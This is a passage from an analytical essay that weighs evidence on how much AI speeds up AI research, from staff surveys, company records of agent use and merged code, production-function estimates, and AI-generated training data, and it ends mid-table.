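They track the growth of uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means no effect. As uplift rises from 1.25x to 4x, this gain grows twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. They raise this estimate of the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run capability trend.

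Whether the bias cancels depends on which aspect of the exaggeration stays constant. The table below converts the same reported figures into true ones under three invented rules. In the first, staff always report three times the true gain. In the second, they always report 1.5 times the true uplift, which is about the size of the error in the early-2025 trial. In the third, the exaggeration grows with the uplift, following a power law that turns a true 2x into a reported 3x, as in METR's medians for value and speed.

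| Reported uplift | Gain tripled | Uplift multiplied by 1.5 | Exaggeration grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 1.08x | 0.83x | 1.15x |
| 4x | 2x | 2.67x | 2.4x |
| 12x | 4.67x | 8x | 4.8x |
| Doubling time of gain, first two rows | 2.0 months | None, since the gain starts below zero | 2.2 months |

The argument works fairly well here. The growth rate is exactly right under the first rule and only slightly too fast under the third, even though the 12x figure is far from the truth in both cases. The calculation fails under the second rule, but that rule still implies rapid improvement.

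A bias that changes for other reasons would distort the measured growth more. If staff answered about their whole job in 2025 and about the tasks they give to agents in autumn 2026, much of the growth could come from that change. The bias would also grow if people ran more agents in parallel and ignored the waiting, filled more of their week with low-value tasks, or forgot more about working by hand. People polled soon after a new model arrives may think of the tasks it has just made easy, before they notice what still slows them down. Experience with AI might instead reduce the bias by making people better judges.

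The doubling time also depends on the starting point. Lifland and colleagues start at 1.25x, but if we start with the 1.5x from the 132-person survey in August 2025 and end with the poll in March 2026, the doubling time rises from two months to 2.7. The gain reported in METR's survey, which asked everyone about both years in the same words, grew much more slowly. It rose from 0.3 to 1 over twelve months, a doubling time of about seven months. Anthropic's staff had better models than most of METR's respondents, so some of the difference is probably real. But METR's respondents also had to remember how much AI helped them a year earlier, which is another possible source of error.

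In METR's fixed-task pilot, a rough check that does not rely on anyone's opinion, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. If the median of 2x for Opus 4.6 was right, uplift with Fable 5 would be 3.6x, well short of 12x. The internal models behind the 12x may be considerably stronger than Fable 5, and one optimization task can't represent all of research. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that some of the growth in self-reports came from changes in what people were reporting.

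### Estimates from outside the companies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has published some of the most specific outside guesses about the speedup from AI. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he put the speedup of engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x at the start of April, up from 1.4x at the start of the year. Engineering here includes meetings and design decisions as well as writing code. He put the speedup of AI progress as a whole at only 1.15x to 1.2x.

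Greenblatt accepted that many individual tasks now took people a third to a tenth of the time. But he thought workers had shifted towards tasks where AI helps most, and that the resulting code was often sloppier and less well understood. He wrote that people might say their current work would take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, a range that includes both the 4x from March and the 12x from autumn. His own figure of 1.6x is for serial uplift.

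After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the engineering speedup to about 1.75x and guessed 1.55x for researchers' work as a whole. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the overall figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He would rather survey a few people who have thought carefully about the definitions than a representative sample of staff, whereas METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity.

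Other outsiders gave higher figures. Kwa concluded in July that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, although others at METR disagreed. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding uplift was 2x, based partly on the 4x survey and partly on Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labor.

In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic made most of these figures look low. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (reported in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year (cited in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called the AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected" and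 shortened their forecasts (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, inferred from the doubled pace that researcher uplift was perhaps 10x. She called this figure very uncertain but said it fits well with the staff's 12x. By the arithmetic in Greenblatt's April essay, an uplift of about 5x could double the pace. The staff's answer could fit that figure too, since the third rule in the table above converts a reported 12x into a true 4.8x.

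METR may be better able to judge which reading is right. According to Lorica, its team saw Anthropic's employee surveys and interviewed about 15 staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

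## Company records of code, agents and experiments

AI companies also keep records that don't depend on what their staff believe, such as how long agents ran, how much code people merged and how many experiments they started. OpenAI and Anthropic both published some of these figures in 2026. Most compare a company with its own past, so they don't measure the effect of AI. The companies choose what to release, and Toner and colleagues say the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

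### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI compared the time its agents spent running with the time its research staff spent working. Until June, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. By OpenAI's second report, in November, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On an average day, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at some point.

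Runtime measures only how long agents run, so 5.7 doesn't mean that everyone has gained nearly six colleagues. An agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person two hours, or it may spend all night repeating an approach that doesn't work. A researcher who starts five agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer also uses five times as much agent time as one who starts a single agent.

OpenAI's survey of 101 of its staff implied a much smaller number. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative is no agents at all, six people with agents would do about as well as ten without, which is a parallel uplift of 10/6, or about 1.7x. This is a self-report, so it may be unreliable, and a team that could choose which four people to lose would give up less than 40% of its output.

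Spending grew even faster than runtime. The table shows usage valued at API list prices, which outside developers pay. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the September figures follow from the growth rates it gives.

| Measure | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | Over $600 | About $1,480 | $2,400 |
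| 90th-percentile researcher, per day | Over $7,000 | About $11,200 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | | 5.7 |

Median spending roughly quadrupled in two months, while average runtime less than doubled, though comparing a median with an average is imprecise. OpenAI warned that spending can rise because people use agents more, because they switch to more expensive models, or because the models and the software around them change behavior. The same job may therefore have cost more in October than in August. Counts of output have similar problems. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's median researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025, but research at OpenAI did not become 50 times as fast.

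The amount of computing power OpenAI uses to run agents is still weak evidence that they help. OpenAI could sell that computing power or use it for experiments, so it presumably thinks running the agents is a better use.

### Experiments and requests for help

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026 since the company started counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the same period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without using AI.

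A count of experiments also doesn't measure how much each one matters, and August was unusual in this respect. On August 7, OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on Astra, then its newest model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI interprets this as researchers switching to other work when they could not use Astra. They presumably had a reason to prefer Astra, so some of the experiments behind the August record were probably second choices.

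OpenAI also reported that its researchers ask one another for help less often. Posts fell in one of their main technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These declines are more informative than a count of tokens, because nobody can increase them by running more agents. They suggest that AI has removed one source of delay, though we can't infer from them how much time researchers used to lose that way.

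OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. If so, the activities that are easiest to count will speed up more than research as a whole.

### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI thinks the success rate on tasks researchers actually assign could be more informative about research progress than the amount of code, though harder to validate. To estimate this rate for the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded and how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. A task could count as successful even if a person had helped the agent. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight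 hours.

In November, OpenAI used an updated method and counted only successes without human intervention. For tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Rates also varied by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users.

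OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Suppose a team delegates only those two kinds of work, and its agents never improve. If 20% of its tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 36%. If people learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 60%, the success rate rises to 57%. A changing mix can also hide progress, because people may give agents harder problems of the same length as the agents improve. The success rate could then stay flat while the agents do much more useful work.

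A success rate also doesn't measure how much time an agent saves. For example, a three-hour task might take 15 minutes to explain to the agent and 30 minutes to check, and the researcher might have to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails.

| Chance of unaided success | Expected human time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two to four hours, March) | 3.06 hours | 0.98x |
| 46% (two to four hours, October) | 2.37 hours | 1.27x |
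| 25% (inference and serving code) | 3.00 hours | 1.00x |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.38 hours | 2.17x |

With these invented figures, delegating lost a little time in March but saved time by October. Real figures vary. Checking a monitoring report may take two minutes, and a failed attempt often leaves something a researcher can use. But the example shows why doubling the success rate need not double anyone's speed, and why the choice of tasks to delegate matters so much.

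The success rate covers only tasks that someone has already thought of. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

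### Merged code and automation levels at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. It gives the earlier period as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another, and Kwa takes it to be 2021 to 2024. The choice makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb only in 2025. It was 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

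The figure averages merged code over everyone who contributed any in the past twelve months, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of the increase. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, but it also calls 8x "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic says the work would not have happened without AI, so it was probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

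Human code review also limits the gains. Anthropic says it became a bottleneck once people started merging more code. The company now has Claude read every proposed change before it is merged. When it tested this automated reviewer on its past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

Anthropic has also charted the share of its AI research and development that Claude does at each of several levels of automation. At the level where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent, and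 the ratings come partly from Claude.

If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and nothing else got faster, people would finish the same work in 74% of the time, an uplift of about 1.35x. Supervision takes some time, so the gain from this work would be smaller. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, which would raise the total by an unknown amount.

### From code to researcher uplift

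In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what Anthropic's 8x says about researcher uplift. He starts from a *production function*, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output. The simplest common one, called Cobb-Douglas, is

$$Y = C^{\beta} N^{1-\beta}$$

where $Y$ is the value of a researcher's output, $C$ is the amount of code they write, $N$ is the amount of everything else they do, and $\beta$ is the share of time they spent on code before AI. Kwa sets $\beta$ at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code. Under this formula, people do best by spending the same share of their time on code as before, so $N$ stays where it was. If code output rises by a factor $M$, researcher uplift is

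$$U = M^{\beta} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$$

This is much higher than the 1.78x uplift that the method used for the invented company at the start would give. That method assumes the researcher only repeats the old week's tasks, so if coding goes eight times as fast, 20 hours of coding become 2.5 while the other 20 hours stay the same. Kwa's model gives a higher uplift because the researcher uses the saved time to write more code, and the extra code has value.

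How much value it has depends on the *elasticity of substitution* ($\sigma$), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. Kwa's examples are shoes and spreads. Extra left shoes are useless without right shoes, so their elasticity is zero. Margarine can replace butter almost completely, so theirs is high. Cobb-Douglas is the case where $\sigma = 1$. Nobody knows the right value for code and the rest of research, so Kwa uses a more general formula that allows any value:

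$$Y = \left[\beta C^{\rho} + (1-\beta) N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Let $k$ be the coding uplift, measured in code per hour. If researchers divide their time to get the most value, it follows that

$$U = \left[\beta k^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

We know how much code people merged but not how fast they wrote it. The two are related, because the amount of code is speed multiplied by time:

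$$M = k \cdot \frac{\text{share of time on code now}}{\text{share of time on code before AI}}$$

The best share of time to spend on code now is $\beta k^{\sigma-1}/U^{\sigma-1}$. Putting this into the previous line gives

$$M = k^{\sigma}\, U^{1-\sigma}$$

For any chosen elasticity, the equations for $U$ and $M$ now have only two unknowns, $k$ and $U$. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, Kwa gets these solutions:

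| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift k | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Researcher uplift is nearly the same in the rows for elasticities of 0.5 and 2, at 2.75x and 2.91x, but the two rows describe very different companies. With an elasticity of 0.5, code is of limited use without more thinking and analysis to go with it, so researchers cut their coding from half their time to 17%. To merge eight times as much code, they would have to write it 23 times as fast. With an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time on it and need a coding uplift of only 4.8x to merge eight times as much.

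This happens because the two unknowns offset each other. If people wrote code very fast and the extra code were also very valuable, they would have merged far more than eight times as much, and they would have merged less if both speed and value were low. The match is especially close at 8x because $M$ happens to be near $e^2$ (about 7.4), where the first-order effect of elasticity disappears, but the range stays fairly narrow at other values too. If code output had risen fourfold, researcher uplift would be 2.14x with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.87x with an elasticity of 2.

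Knowing the coding uplift would be less helpful. If we knew $k$ was 8, $U$ could still be 2.2x or 4.5x, depending on which of those two elasticities was right. Kwa therefore prefers to start from code output, as long as people divide their time sensibly.

The share of time spent on code before AI matters more than the elasticity. Kwa says he is substantially uncertain about that share and keeps it at one half for simplicity. If the true share was one third, the Cobb-Douglas estimate falls from 2.83x to 2x.

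### Is the extra code worth as much?

Kwa also tries a version that separates low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, from high-stakes code, such as changes to a large training run. He assumes that the uplift on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the uplift on low-stakes code, and that neither kind can easily replace the other. If researchers split their coding time evenly between the two before AI, then to reach 8x overall, AI would have to speed up low-stakes code by 22.6x and high-stakes code by 2.8x. Low-stakes code would then take up about a quarter of coding time but provide nearly three quarters of the lines. Researcher uplift would be 2.49x. It would fall from 2.66x to 2.33x as low-stakes code's original share of coding time rose from 30% to 90%.

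These estimates assume that 8x as many lines means 8x as much real code, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added more lines per task when they could use it (95% interval 1.22x to 2.57x). Kwa uses 1.83x as a central estimate, though he calls it sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives about 4.4x as much real code, and the version with two kinds of code then gives a researcher uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

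Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he has heard that newer models aren't much wordier, so most of the later rise from 2.5x to 8x should be real. Even if the entire initial rise to 2.5x was padding, a 3.2-fold increase would remain, for which Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of 1.79x. But Kwa points out that researchers who produce code very fast may stop reading it, and unread code can become more bloated even if the model doesn't change.

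Some of the extra code may come from low-value Cadillac tasks. Kwa has seen people at METR build a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Redwood Research similarly guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers' productivity would probably rise less than twofold, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very low value.

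Kwa's formula already allows for some of this, since each additional line is worth less than the one before. He also suggests a minimum value for the code. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast and someone still chooses to spend an hour on it, they must think the result is worth at least an hour of their ordinary work. The task would have taken 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of ordinary work.

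That argument works only if people spend their time well. Kwa admits they may not, because directing agents can be fun and convenient, and company policy may encourage it. He thinks this problem probably gets worse as uplift grows.

A lot depends on this assumption. If research needed code and other work in a fixed proportion, researchers who spent half their time on code and wrote only what they needed could never do more than double their code output, however fast AI made them. Kwa concludes from the eightfold increase that the proportion can't be fixed. But the increase in lines of code is also consistent with a fixed proportion if people merged a great deal of code they didn't need.

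The 8x also covers more than research. Anthropic builds products as well as models, and its count includes anyone who merged code in the past year. Suppose there are equal numbers of researchers and product engineers, and both groups used to merge the same amount of code. If product engineers now merge 12 times as much and researchers 4 times as much, the average is 8x, but Cobb-Douglas gives researchers an uplift of 2x. Kwa accepts that research would have sped up less if the gains are concentrated in other jobs. He thinks any change in the mix of contributors is unlikely to have distorted the average much.

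### The disagreement within METR

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single number. Rush gives more weight to the objections. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x than to 8x. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who is counted.

The table below applies the Cobb-Douglas formula to each view of the code and to three possible shares of time spent on code before AI:

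| Increase in useful code | Uplift if coding took a third of the time | Uplift if half | Uplift if two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x, at face value | 2.0x | 2.8x | 4.0x |
| 4.4x, after Kwa's correction for wordiness | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x |
| 2.5x, Rush's example | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.8x |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. He argues that the figure would fall below 2x only if wordiness, low-value code or badly spent time had very large effects and AI helped little with everything else. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83x would become 3.22x. Some evidence for such help comes from Anthropic, which picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion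 better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But this selection favored the models, and on 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

Rush's combination doesn't seem extreme. A wordiness factor of 1.5 is near the low end of what METR measured, and the 800 API fixes show that at least some of the new code was work Anthropic would not have paid people to do. The 8x figure is therefore good evidence that AI has made researchers considerably faster, but we can't use it to determine whether the uplift is above or below 2x.

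Anthropic could narrow the range with information it already has or could easily collect. Kwa suggests measuring how staff now divide their time. If they still spend about half their time on code, the elasticity is near 1, while a share near 17% would point to 0.5. Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies track researchers' time and that outside groups build software to make this easier. Anthropic could also separate research code from product code and check how much of each it can delete without losing anything.

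Epoch AI has tried estimating effort instead of counting lines. It had language models estimate how long each merged change to Codex's public code by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. This method doesn't directly reward padded code, but the models can misjudge the time, and without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Epoch AI therefore treats the result only as an upper bound on the time saved.

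## AI's part in choosing and creating training data

AI also affects new models through their training data, and counts of merged code or agent hours miss most of this contribution. A script that has one model rewrite a billion web pages may be only a few hundred lines long, but the rewritten pages can change the next model's abilities.

Developers use models to select and create training data. A model scores documents, and the developer drops those with low scores or changes the mixture of code, encyclopedia articles, forum posts and other text. Models also create text for pretraining by rewriting existing pages in a more useful form.

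Models also write tasks for reinforcement learning. A model might write a math problem whose answer is a single number, or a coding task with tests that a correct program must pass, so that software can check which attempts to reward. Practice environments extend this to longer work. One might contain a software project with a bug, and the model being trained succeeds if the project's tests pass afterwards. Where no simple check exists, as with a summary or an essay, another model can grade the answers against written criteria.

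### Choosing documents

Developers have long filtered web text with rules written by people, such as deleting every line that doesn't end in punctuation. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to make these choices by scoring the text. The model has only 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The scorer reads a batch of documents and gives each document $x_i$ a score $\phi(x_i)$. A formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

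$$w_i = \frac{e^{\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(x_j)}}$$

A separate language model then trains on the batch for a step, and documents with higher weights change it more. After two such steps, the researchers measure how well the language model predicts text it hasn't seen. They trace the calculation backwards to find whether weighting each document slightly more would have improved or worsened those predictions, and adjust the scorer accordingly. They repeat this many times with eight language models of 400 million parameters each.

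The trained scorer discards the lowest-scoring documents. The best share to discard was 75% for the Pile, a lightly filtered collection, so the scorer had to process four documents for each one it kept. For C4, already filtered by strict hand-written rules, the best share was 10%. The scorer learned to reject garbled characters, scanning errors and private encryption keys, as a person would. It also gave low scores to text in other languages, because the goal was to improve predictions of a collection that is 97% English. A company that wanted a multilingual model would need a different goal.

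Billion-parameter models trained on filtered text needed up to 46.6% less compute to match models trained on unfiltered text. That figure includes the compute used to score the documents but not to train the scorer, which takes about 58.4% of the compute for training a single billion-parameter model. In the best case, then, the first filtered model takes 53.4% + 58.4%, or about 112%, of the compute for an unfiltered one, and the method saves compute overall once a second model is trained on filtered text. AI selection helped a lot on text that people had cleaned little. On C4, which people had cleaned heavily, the gains were minor, and on some tests the filtered model never matched the unfiltered one.

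### Rewriting documents

By 2025, rewriting web text had become the main way to create pretraining data, according to DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025). DatologyAI, which sells data curation, lists GPT-5, Grok, Kimi K2 and Qwen-2.5 among the models whose developers reported substantial use of rewriting or meaningful gains from it.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to rewrite each page in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They wrote four prompts, which had the model turn a page into a math problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, or a tutorial. The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, has 1.35 billion documents and 486 billion tokens. Generating it took about 14,700 GPU-hours, or roughly six days on 100 GPUs.

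To test each format, the researchers mixed the rewritten text with ordinary web text and trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens. The model trained with the table format averaged 17.2 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web dataset. In earlier tests, models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those trained on a mixture, especially on questions about everyday situations.

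People made the most important decisions in this pipeline when they chose the formats and wrote the prompts. These choices mattered more than the size of the rewriting model. With the math prompt, a model with 27 billion parameters produced slightly worse training data than one with 1 billion (14.8 against 15.3). The AI rewrote the pages, which no person could have done.

### Turning a better dataset into a number

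To measure how much better one dataset is than another, researchers train *matched models*, which have the same size, design and training settings but different data. They then ask how much more compute the model trained on the worse data needs to match the other's score.

DatologyAI did this with models of 8 billion parameters. One trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a web dataset with very little curation, and averaged 56.6% on 14 benchmarks. A matched model trained on BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's mixture of web text and rewritten text, reached that score after 23.2 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the ratio is

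$$\frac{6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (180 \times 10^9)}{6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (23.2 \times 10^9)} = \frac{180}{23.2} \approx 7.7$$

The model size cancels out, and RedPajama needs about 7.7 times as much training compute to produce the same result. The ratio is very different against Nemotron-Synth, another dataset of text rewritten by AI:

| Compared with | Its accuracy after 180 billion tokens | BeyondWeb tokens needed to match it | Ratio |
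|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 56.6% | 23.2 billion | 7.7x |
| Nemotron-Synth | 61.1% | 66.2 billion | 2.7x |

A developer that already trained on something like Nemotron-Synth would gain 2.7x, not 7.7x, from switching to DatologyAI's data. Some of the 7.7x gain probably comes from better source pages rather than AI rewriting, because DatologyAI rewrote pages from a high-quality subset of a different web collection.

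The ratio also depends on the score at which we compare the models. The BeyondWeb model reached 63.7% after training on the full 180 billion tokens. A model trained on RedPajama might need far more than 7.7 times the compute to reach that score, or might never reach it.

These ratios count only the tokens used in training, but producing synthetic text also takes compute. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the data pipeline accounted for 19.2% of the total compute for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. If BeyondWeb's share were the same, its advantage over RedPajama would fall from 7.7x to about 6.2x. The advantage would fall less if a developer reused the data for several models.

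The tests may favor synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues warn that data can suit a benchmark's format without being of higher quality in general. Training text full of questions and answers may improve a model more at benchmark questions than at other tasks. Their table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on a test of everyday reasoning.

### Why the result isn't an uplift figure

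The 7.7-fold saving in compute doesn't measure how much faster AI made DatologyAI's researchers. We can't calculate that uplift, because there is no sensible answer to how long this work would have taken them without AI.

Counting the hours saved would overstate how much AI sped up the work on FinePhrase, because nobody would have hired people to write the dataset. At three quarters of a word per token, it contains about 365 billion words, which would take one person about 180,000 years to write at 1,000 words an hour and 2,000 hours a year. If ten people spent a month building it with AI, the hours saved would imply an uplift of more than 200,000x. Without AI, the team would have trained on ordinary web text or spent the month improving hand-written filters.

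Turning a compute ratio into a rate is also hard. Suppose software progress normally triples a company's effective compute each year, and AI-written data then doubles it once, which is worth about 7.6 months of ordinary progress. If the company took a year to find the new data recipe while still making its usual improvements, software progress was 63% faster that year; if it took four years, progress was 16% faster over that period. Progress then returns to its old rate unless the company finds another such improvement, perhaps because its next model writes better data.

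AI can write candidate datasets quickly, but testing them uses experiment compute, because researchers have to train a model to find out whether a dataset is any good. Reading samples can mislead them. Niklaus and colleagues inspected 1,000 math problems from each of two rewriting models. All of Qwen 3's had a clear problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. SmolLM2's data still produced better models, probably because it was more varied. 115 of Qwen 3's samples opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. Each training run used 64 high-end chips, and the team did 72 runs just to check how much results varied by chance.

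Full-size training runs are expensive, so developers test recipes on small models and hope the results carry over. Sometimes they do. Calian and colleagues found that the best share of documents to discard was the same for models of 50 million and 1 billion parameters. DatologyAI's lead over Nemotron-Synth was 3.1 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion, with no clear trend. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested recipes that start training on artificial data, such as strings of nested brackets. It found that two of them helped somewhat at the smallest compute budget, but found no evidence that any scaled better than ordinary training. Frontier models are much larger than all of these, so applying even a consistent result from 1 to 8 billion parameters to them is a long extrapolation.

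Part of the gain may also come from passing an existing model's ability on to a new one. A model rewriting a page about volcanoes can add facts it learned elsewhere, and the new model then learns them. This helps a company catching up with stronger models, but the company with the strongest model has no better model to learn from.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, larger rewriting models should produce much better data, and in most of Niklaus and colleagues' tests they didn't. DatologyAI also found that simple summaries of web pages by a model with 8 billion parameters were almost as useful as Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by a larger model. Models trained partly on the summaries scored 46.7%, compared with 47.1% for Cosmopedia and 45.5% for web text alone. Packing the same information into fewer words seems to help by itself. Still,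 even a small rewriting model has usually been trained on far more than the 20 billion or so tokens in these experiments, so it has plenty of knowledge to pass on.

Outsiders can't check most of the recipes that matter. Niklaus and colleagues tested two simple prompts from the BeyondWeb paper, one to continue a page and one to summarize it, and neither produced better training data than the best ordinary web text. DatologyAI had used those prompts as baselines and reported much better results for its full method, which is part of its product, so the test wasn't a failed replication. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share commercially sensitive measurements of AI research automation only with auditors or government officials. For training data, those measurements might include a comparison of matched models trained with and without the AI-written part of a company's own mixture.

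### Gains that can be timed

AI's contribution is easier to measure when it improves an existing program, because engineers can time the program before and after the change. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known example, a coding agent. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automated tests run and score each version, and the system builds on the best versions.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in one of Gemini's *kernels*, the small routines that processors run over and over during training. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saving was 1% of total training time, the kernel took up only about 5% of the total, which is the most that even an infinitely fast version could have saved.

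Optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to days of automated experiments. If three weeks became three days, the work went seven times as fast, and the engineers may have saved even more of their own time because they didn't have to work throughout the three days. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

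More recent cases include larger gains. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the AlphaEvolve agent took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), where earlier work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind also lists synthetic data generation among the agent's uses, but gives no figure for the benefit.

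AlphaEvolve edited low-level chip instructions to speed up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. Engineers usually leave those instructions to automatic tools, so we have no human baseline for estimating how many hours of work the agent replaced.

How much AI speeds up a program also doesn't measure how much it speeds up the programmer. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small neural network and asks the model to make it faster. Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, according to the commentary *Anthropic Mythos Preview internal data*. This doesn't imply an uplift of 13x, because we don't know how long a person would need to reach 52x. The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Google's engineers had already worked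 hard on Gemini's kernels, so a 23% speedup there may have been a greater achievement than a much larger speedup on less optimized code.

### Could data become the bottleneck?

Developers have already collected most of the web text that is easy to get, and a model learns less each time it trains on the same pages. If good data runs out, a company with much faster researchers might still make little progress. Forecasts that assume data will improve as fast as algorithms would then be too optimistic. But if AI can supply the missing data, it contributes more to progress than its coding uplift suggests.

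DatologyAI tested whether synthetic text can make up for a shortage. It trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and varied how much of the text was new:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
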